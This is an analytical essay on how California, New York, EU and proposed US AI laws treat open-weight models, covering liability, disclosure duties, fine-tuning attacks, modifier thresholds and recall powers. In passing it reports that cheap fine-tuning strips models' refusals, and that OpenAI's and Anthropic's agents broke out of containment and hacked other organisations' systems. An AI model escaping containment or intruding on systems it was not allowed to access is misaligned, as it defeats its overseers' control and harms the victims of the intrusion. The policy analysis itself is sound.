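This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the bill invented the duty, but it is overstated. The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for fines and damages and seek a court order before any harm occurred. It would have required developers to write down their risks and precautions, which Mowshowitz himself says would help claimants find out whether a company had been careful. Above all, it would have made explicit that the duty covered derivatives. Mowshowitz believes existing law already covered them, but a judge could have ruled that a developer owes no duty over what criminals do with altered copies. The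 bill would have left developers who were counting on such a ruling worse off.

Lee quoted Mowshowitz as saying, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Mowshowitz reasoned that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled a catastrophe, the criminal could not have managed by other means, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. If Meta could not meet that standard for some future model, he argued, it would have a safety problem that it should solve before publishing the model. In his view, the standard would affect open-weight models more than hosted ones only to the extent that open-weight models were more dangerous.

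Lee accepted the logic for existential risks but doubted it for ordinary ones. The worked example suggests another reason for doubt. Mowshowitz's argument holds if the law stops only the releases that a well-informed court would call negligent. But lawyers have to advise before anyone knows what a court will decide, so they will also stop some releases that the court would not have called negligent. If a company declined to publish a model, an outsider could not easily tell whether the model was too dangerous or the company's lawyers were nervous.

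### Making the standard more predictable

A legislator who wants to keep the standard of care can reduce this uncertainty by providing for official guidance. SB 1047, for example, directed a state agency to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that such guidance can influence a court's view of what is reasonable. A developer that followed it closely would therefore have had a better defence. Such guidance would help publishers of weights only if it included steps they could take.

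*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing to protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from negligence claims over what their users do. One version is a complete safe harbour, which would bar such claims. Another is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. In the worked example, a presumption that cut the chance of losing from one in four to one in ten would reduce the expected damages to $100 million, and the developer would publish. But victims would find it harder to win when a developer had been careless, and a complete safe harbour would remove much of the reason to be careful about misuse.

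More certainty would sometimes count against release. A developer that publishes weights can always comply with a standard of reasonable care, because it only has to take the precautions that are reasonable for it. But one of those precautions is to withhold the weights, and sometimes that will be the only adequate one. The clearest case is a model that is the first to give novices substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, when its developer has no durable way to remove that ability. The developer could still have complied with SB 1047 by hosting the model behind safeguards that reduced the risk enough. The bill would have banned open release of such models, as its supporters intended.

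## Disclosure laws in California and New York

Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) of September 29. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not mention open weights, and exempting them would not have answered any of these objections. Twelve days earlier, however, he had spoken of "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the veto in a letter titled *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

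Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which came out in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The law took effect in January 2026. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care, nor does it ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature also left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

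### What a publisher of weights must do under SB 53

SB 53 places lighter duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones only on large frontier developers, whose corporate groups had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, provides for fines only against large developers. A start-up that published the weights of a model above the threshold would have to issue a short report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

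A large developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it reviews its mitigations when deciding whether to release a model. The bill did not prescribe any particular standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Cybersecurity is one of the ten topics, but only for "unreleased" weights, so a company that plans to publish a model must explain how it protects the weights from theft before release but not after.

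The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report lists the model's intended uses, languages and any general restrictions on use, which for an open-weight model would be the licence terms. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. All of this can go in a model card, the documentation page developers commonly publish with a model.

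The duty to report arises when a developer "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment and carries the same duties as selling access. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. A company could begin a staged release with vetted testers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, before publishing anything.

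Finally, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. For a publisher of weights, the obvious danger is overstating its safeguards. A company might well be in breach if it advertised that its model refuses to discuss pathogens without mentioning that cheap fine-tuning can remove the refusal.

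A company can do all of this without any control over other people's copies.

### Altered copies and misuse that the developer cannot see

SB 53 does not define derivatives and has little need to, because its duties concern what a developer does with its own models. Someone who spends $50,000 on fine-tuning a published model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and a small modifier has used very little. The law's method of counting adds fine-tuning to the original training run, but the definition's wording implies that a modifier does not inherit the original developer's total.

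Under SB 53, the original developer is not responsible for what others do when they modify its model, but it should still consider them in advance. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to a catastrophe, and deploying includes handing the model over for modification. A framework that considered only the unaltered model would be hard to reconcile with that definition. However, the law does not require any specific test of altered versions, such as the hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

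The definition covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directed an altered model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack would fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. This gap matters for open weights because hacking is probably the hardest dangerous ability to leave out of a good programming model.

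A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes a draft from mid-2025, explains that developers would not face penalties for missing incidents they could not have known about, such as misuse of an open-source model. The final wording supports this reading, because the deadline runs from discovery. The framework must cover how the developer identifies incidents, so the developer needs some method, such as monitoring news reports and public derivatives of its models. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to the state.

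Few cases of misuse would qualify anyway. In general, an incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows increased risk. One category is the "unauthorized" modification of weights that leads to death or injury. A permissive licence lets anyone modify the model, so fine-tuning a copy to make a weapon that kills someone might not count as unauthorized. It arguably would count if the licence forbade modifying the model to make weapons, so a developer with a stricter licence could have more to report.

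Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that this high threshold might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. In an early test of the law, OpenAI's own agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, and California concluded that the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A similar attack by a downloaded model would presumably go unreported too.

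### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) required a large developer to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and forbade it to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from mass-casualty weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. As in California, deploying a model included making it available for modification and copying.

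The bill dealt with altered copies much more directly than SB 53 does. The developer's written safety protocol had to describe in detail how it tested whether people could misuse or modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that increased the risk. Reportable incidents included malicious use of a model's weights and the critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". An incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, but a widely downloaded copy with its refusals removed might have met that condition. The bill also covered smaller models that a company trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. Neither state's current law has an equivalent provision, so a large company can publish a small distilled model without a transparency report.

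The Future of Privacy Forum listed the ban on unreasonable risk under strict liability, which is misleading because the clause depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. The clause worked much like the release ban in SB 1047 and left the same uncertainty, because the bill did not define unreasonable risk.

New York's bill did give developers one extra defence. A harm inflicted by another person did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless it met three conditions:

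- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

A developer that published weights would have had a good argument on the second condition. If millions of people download a model, its developer can foresee that one of them might try to make a weapon, but such an attempt is less clearly a probable consequence of publishing. The third condition would have been harder to meet, since a prosecutor could argue that hosting the model instead of releasing its weights was an available security measure. The defence might have protected many open releases, but no developer could have been sure that it would protect theirs.

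Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained in her signing memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the amended law closely follows California's.

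The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one that contains neither the ban on deployment nor the duty to put safeguards in place. The new article also omits the defence about other people's conduct, a change that Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) presents as broadening the law. Losing the defence hardly matters to a publisher of weights, because the ban that made it valuable is gone too.

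| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Safeguards | Those the developer's own framework promises | "Appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risk | Those the developer's own framework promises |
| Tests for risks from modification | Not specified | The safety protocol must describe them | Not specified |
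| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning of it or having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after determining or having reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order among the listed remedies for a violation | No | Yes | No |

One provision of the amended Act still bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is a form of registration and involves no assessment of the model. A hospital that runs downloaded weights would not be penalized for lacking a filing. The penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a model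 without one, but it applies only to filings that the section requires, and the section requires them only from large frontier developers.

The Department of Financial Services will enforce this requirement and can write rules to implement the Act, which specifically mentions further reporting and publication requirements. The department could require more demanding disclosure, perhaps including results from altered versions of a model, but it would struggle to justify a new ban on release under that power.

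### Promises that a publisher cannot keep

Both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework and provide for fines if it does not. The framework has to apply to the company's frontier models generally, and a company that mostly hosts its models will naturally describe safeguards that a host can apply, such as filtering requests and checking accounts. If it promises to apply those safeguards to every model above a certain level of danger, it could not publish the weights of such a model without breaking its promise. A disclosure law could therefore restrict open release through the company's own commitments.

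The company chooses those words, though, and can write separate rules for open-weight models. It might promise to test altered versions with a stated budget, set a lower danger threshold and release in stages, much as Tse and colleagues recommend. It can do all of these things before release, regardless of what others later do to the model. Promising an outcome would be a mistake. If a company undertakes to keep its model's refusals working, it will break that promise as soon as somebody fine-tunes them away, whereas it can keep a promise to test how easily they can be removed.

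A company also needs to limit what its framework promises about models after release. A commitment to repair or withdraw any model involved in an incident should cover only the copies the company holds. If the company adopts a stricter framework next year, that framework should state that it does not apply to weights published this year.

A company that words its framework badly can also change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, and neither law requires notice beforehand. It seems a company could revise its framework, publish the weights the next day and explain the revision a few weeks later. The objection is therefore mostly a reason to draft carefully. The same flexibility makes a framework a weak restraint on a company determined to publish.

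Companies also have a reason to promise little, because their promises are enforceable. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, which leaves somewhat less room for vague language.

Ordinary negligence law poses a separate risk, since both statutes leave existing legal duties and remedies in place. A transparency report, like the written protocols under SB 1047, could give a later victim evidence against the developer, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing the weights. California has since created a voluntary system of government-credentialed auditors, whose audits are relevant to a developer's liability but not conclusive, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. That may reassure some developers, though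 it offers much less protection than a safe harbour.

### Dangerous releases that remain lawful

Suppose a large developer finds, as in the earlier example, that cheap fine-tuning enables its new model to give competent guidance on making a pathogen. Its framework requires the chief executive to weigh the benefits of each release against the risks. She reviews the test results and approves the release, and the company publishes the weights with an accurate summary of the tests. The company has complied with SB 53, and it would also comply with the amended RAISE Act if it had filed its disclosure statement. SB 1047 would probably have forbidden the release, and the original RAISE Act might have as well.

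People who wanted a duty to prevent harm lost a great deal in these disclosure laws. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE Act because it would have provided recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce minimum safety standards. According to Pho, Wiener himself said after the Hugging Face hack that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

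Supporters of disclosure think it is too early to set such standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, even the free-market Reason Foundation approves of SB 53's limited scope.

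This case for disclosure is weakest for open weights. If a report on a hosted model alarms people, they can press the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. But a company can publish its report on an open-weight model at the same time as the weights, and public pressure can then affect only its next release. Legislators could reduce this problem without banning anything by requiring the report a month before the weights. Every developer could comply, and outsiders would have time to object, although the company could still ignore them.

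California may still return to stronger duties. According to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory independent verification, wider incident reporting and kill switches.

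## The EU AI Act and open-weight models with systemic risk

A developer can comply with the California and New York laws while publishing a model it knows is dangerous. The stricter EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate the risks as well as disclose them, even if they release the models under an open licence.

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Its duties fall on a model's "provider", normally the original developer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository as part of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the European market, even if the download is free and the developer is based outside Europe. The guidelines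 are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A foreign developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. Any company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead, which gives European businesses a good reason to choose another model.

### The open-source exemption and where it ends

Providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and doesn't need a representative. The reasoning is that published weights,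 together with information about the model's architecture and use, already provide much of the same transparency. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because weights reveal little about training data.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out research-only licences and those that require separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. A developer can sell optional support but can't charge for access. It can also add proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. A licence that forbids developing weapons with the model could therefore qualify, even though the accepted definition of open source does not allow such a term.

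Developers lose the exemption once their model counts as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two thresholds.

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, removes the open-source exemption for models with systemic risk. The reason is in one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, where the exempted duties are described as "transparency-related". Publishing weights makes a model easier to inspect, but not less dangerous. Losing the exemption is a fairly small burden in itself, since it means more paperwork and a representative in Europe. The heavier duties, in Article 55, apply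 only to models with systemic risk and have no open-source exemption.

A developer can contest the presumption. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the capability required rises as the frontier advances. A company could therefore argue that its open-weight model is too far behind the frontier to qualify. The company has to prove this, and it must comply while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as models above that level.

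Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Four duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 describes the duties in general terms (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed measures for meeting them. Samwald and Bengio were among the chairs and vice-chairs of the expert groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025), but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance.

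| Duty in Article 55 | What a signatory of the Code must do | Does this need control over released copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test it before release, including under fine-tuning attacks | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Release it only if the risk is acceptable; restrict, withdraw or recall it if that changes | Yes, if the risk becomes unacceptable after release |
| Track and report serious incidents | Look for incidents, investigate them and report what it knows | No, but it needs information that it may not have |
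| Secure the model | Protect the weights until it publishes or deletes them | No |

The security duty could have been the worst problem, since a company can hardly protect a model's weights from theft while offering them to everyone. Samwald and colleagues avoided this by ending the duty when the weights become public. They also exempted any model less capable than one already available for download.

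Mitigation is more difficult. The Commission expects developers to assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout a model's life, including while people are using it. A publisher of weights can keep assessing, for instance by testing new attacks on its own copy. But if it finds a serious new risk, it can't fix the copies other people have, so it has to do most of its mitigation before release. This is the one place where Article 55 seems to assume that a developer has the control that comes with hosting its model.

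### Testing, margins and monitoring

The Code is much more demanding about altered models than SB 53. A signatory's tests must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the methods of the criminals it is worried about, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one technique. If the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the developer must also test whether that safeguard survives fine-tuning attacks. It then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the model at its full capability. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily for gpt-oss.

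Samwald and colleagues also define "model" to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. They do not specify who must have made these versions, so a popular derivative might count even if someone else had removed its refusals, although the Commission's guidelines treat changes by other parties separately.

Each signatory to the Code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability, and must leave a safety margin. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in what the model can do, and people disabling its safeguards. The developer of a hosted model could base its margin on how often users get past the filters, but an open-weight developer should measure it from a version of the model with refusals removed, as Tse and colleagues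 recommend.

One measure in the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This does not rule out all open-weight releases, even though no known method of training refusals would survive someone determined to remove them. The safeguards are meant to keep the risk acceptable, so a model that isn't dangerous without refusals doesn't need durable ones. If the model is dangerous without them, the developer needs a more durable safeguard. The Code's examples include filtering the training data and not publishing the weights at first.

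A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable and ensures that they will remain so. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. However, the developer writes the criteria in advance and justifies them to a regulator, so it should know better whether a release complies than the developers in Ng's letter, who would have had to wait for a jury to decide. Some uncertainty remains because the AI Office can still find the criteria too lax. The requirement that risks remain acceptable is also harder for developers that publish weights to meet, because they cannot add a filter later if their judgment turns out to be wrong.

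The Code lists methods for monitoring a model after release, which signatories must consider but need not all adopt. One is logging requests and answers, but a publisher can instead use methods such as watching software repositories, forums and known malware, collecting user reports, and supporting outside research. It must monitor the model directly only in products it runs itself. Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by publishing the weights. Evaluators also need the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, and a publisher might prefer to share that version privately.

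Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for harms such as serious damage to property. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, so the misuse of an altered copy probably counts. A developer with no logs will often be unable to explain what happened, but the Code allows it to record that it lacks the information.

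Developers behind the frontier can qualify for lighter obligations. A signatory can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. The developer can then skip outside evaluation and some of the reporting. The April 2024 text of SB 1047 had a similar provision, which let developers rely on a competitor's determination. A developer probably could not use the Code's provision to compare a new open-weight model with a hosted one, because publishing weights creates new ways to misuse a model. The developer also needs to know a great deal about the reference model, including its weights, so the natural choice would be one of its own earlier open-weight models.

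### Who signed the Code

By August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

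Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, but its refusal is weak evidence that the rules don't suit open release. Kaplan's objection was about model developers in general, and Mistral, whose business depends far more on its models than Meta's does, signed.

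A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects non-signatories to show how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs and follows the Code may get a lower fine if it breaks the Act. In principle, a publisher of weights could decline to sign and propose measures better suited to open models.

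### The one-third line for modifiers

The Act does not specify when someone who alters a model becomes responsible for it. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat a downstream modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $20 million at mid-2024 prices.

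| Computing power used by the modifier | Cost at mid-2024 prices | Share of the original | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | $50,000 | 0.08% | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 17% | No |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | $25 million | 42% | Yes |

In this example, the threshold is close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it rises with the size of the original model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power.

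If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company in the middle row would then become a provider. The original developer can therefore spare its modifiers this lower threshold by publishing the amount of computing power it used.

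The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, and that their obligations are then limited. For the basic duties, they have to document only the modification and the data used in it. But under the guidelines, a modified version of a model with systemic risk is presumed to pose systemic risk too. The company that spent $25 million must therefore notify the Commission and carry out all the duties in Article 55 for the resulting model, including any dangerous abilities it inherited.

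The original developer remains the provider of its own model, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the developer and the company modifying the model may both have to comply. The Commission justifies moving responsibility for large modifications to the modifier by saying that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. It would be hard to argue that a developer cannot foresee the effects of removing refusals, since the Code expects signatories to test for this.

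Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need too little computing power to reach any such compute threshold. He cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model. He is right that a person who removes a model's refusals takes on no duties as a provider. For models with systemic risk, though, the original developer must consider in advance that someone may do this. The gap is wider for models below 10^25 FLOP, whose developers usually have no Article 55 duties. Someone could alter a capable small model for a few dollars without anyone having been required to assess the danger.

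The one-third line thus leaves the original developer responsible for assessing and mitigating the risk from modifications below it, but this does not by itself require the developer to pay for any resulting harm. A developer that tested thoroughly and left a sensible margin would not have broken Article 55 merely because somebody later misused its published model and caused harm.

### Product liability from December 2026

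The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a modifier below the one-third threshold and the original developer may both still have to compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, property damage and data loss.

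The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for a price, or in return for most uses of personal data, is commercial, but putting it in an open repository is not by itself. A university that published a model for research would probably be exempt. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its paid services, and a licence as restrictive as Llama's may not count as free and open source. A court may also have to decide whether weights on their own are software.

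Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as its manufacturer. No compute threshold determines what counts as substantial. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it makes the product more hazardous and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee. Removing a model's refusals plausibly makes it more hazardous. But a developer that follows the Code will have foreseen this, so the modification might not count as substantial, and the person who made it might not become liable as the manufacturer. A thorough risk assessment could then help keep liability with the original developer, which would be an odd result.

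Gomes expects the directive to apply most clearly to companies that deploy modified models, and notes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. A person planning an attack is unlikely to market the modified model or to have the money to compensate victims. Victims would instead seek compensation from the original developer, and courts would have to decide whether a model is defective because strangers can easily remove its safeguards. The developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect refusals to survive deliberate tampering. If a court disagreed, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed. The developer also could not rely on the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, since it is well known that safeguards can be removed.

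A company deciding whether to publish may worry more about this liability than about the Act itself, because it can meet the Act's duties before release, while a claim under the directive depends on what happens afterwards.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order mitigation measures or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

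The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, was still covering the Commission's questions to the two companies in late November. Both companies mainly host their models, so their cases give little indication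 of how the office would treat a publisher of weights. A publisher could answer a question about monitoring only by describing its own products and what it had found in public.

EU legislators also amended the Act in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes only changes to other parts of the Act. These changes postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and, from December 2, 2026, ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

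Of the Commission's powers, recall matters most for open weights. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to get it back or disable it, so a recall does not have to succeed. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could probably comply by taking down its own copies and asking platforms to delete theirs, even though nobody can recall every copy of a published model. Such an order would be much less useful to the Commission than one against a host.

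The Commission has far more influence over an open-weight model before its release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the developer does not have to wait for permission to release it. Under the Code, the developer's full report on the model is due only by the day of release. The AI Office can extend that deadline by up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report, and anyone could download the weights in the meantime.

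## Approval before release in the US proposals of 2026

The EU AI Act lets a developer publish its weights without waiting for permission, while several US proposals of 2026 would let the federal government stop a release. This changes the argument about open weights, because a developer can pass a test before release without having any control over other people's copies. Whether an approval rule amounts to a ban therefore depends on what the test measures, and especially on whether the examiners assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards.

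### What the examiners measure

Two hypothetical companies have identical models that refuse to help with pathogens. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning removes the refusals, and the altered model gives competent guidance. One company plans to host its model behind filters and account checks, and the other plans to publish the weights.

| What the examiners measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
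|---|---|---|
| The model's answers with its refusals intact | Passes | Passes |
| The model's abilities without any safeguards | Fails | Fails |
| What a capable attacker could do after release | Passes if the filters and account checks work | Fails |
| What the release adds to the danger from models already public | Passes if the filters and account checks work | Passes only if a similar model is already public |

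Testing with the refusals intact shows examiners little about an open-weight model, since anyone planning an attack would remove them. Testing without any safeguards treats the companies alike, but it would block hosted models whose filters work well, which legislators are unlikely to want. Testing what an attacker could do after release measures the danger best. But once models become dangerous enough, open-weight models would fail this test while hosted ones pass, as critics fear, even if the law never mentions open weights.

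That would ban open-weight release above a certain level of capability. A developer could still pass if it could durably keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, supports independent verification and compares it to crash testing. The comparison fits hosted models better than open-weight ones. Crash testers examine a car as it leaves the factory, and an owner who later removes the airbags mostly endangers the people in that car. Examiners of an open-weight model have to consider what its least responsible owner could modify it to do.

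The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a requirement for approval before release would constrain developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, allows. A shortage of examiners would delay every release if the law required their approval, but would let dangerous models through if the law allowed release unless they objected, and an open-weight release cannot be undone.

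### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The federal government already has a system of approval before release, although it is officially voluntary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws. In June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified government assessment of frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before release, though the order disclaims any licensing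 requirement.

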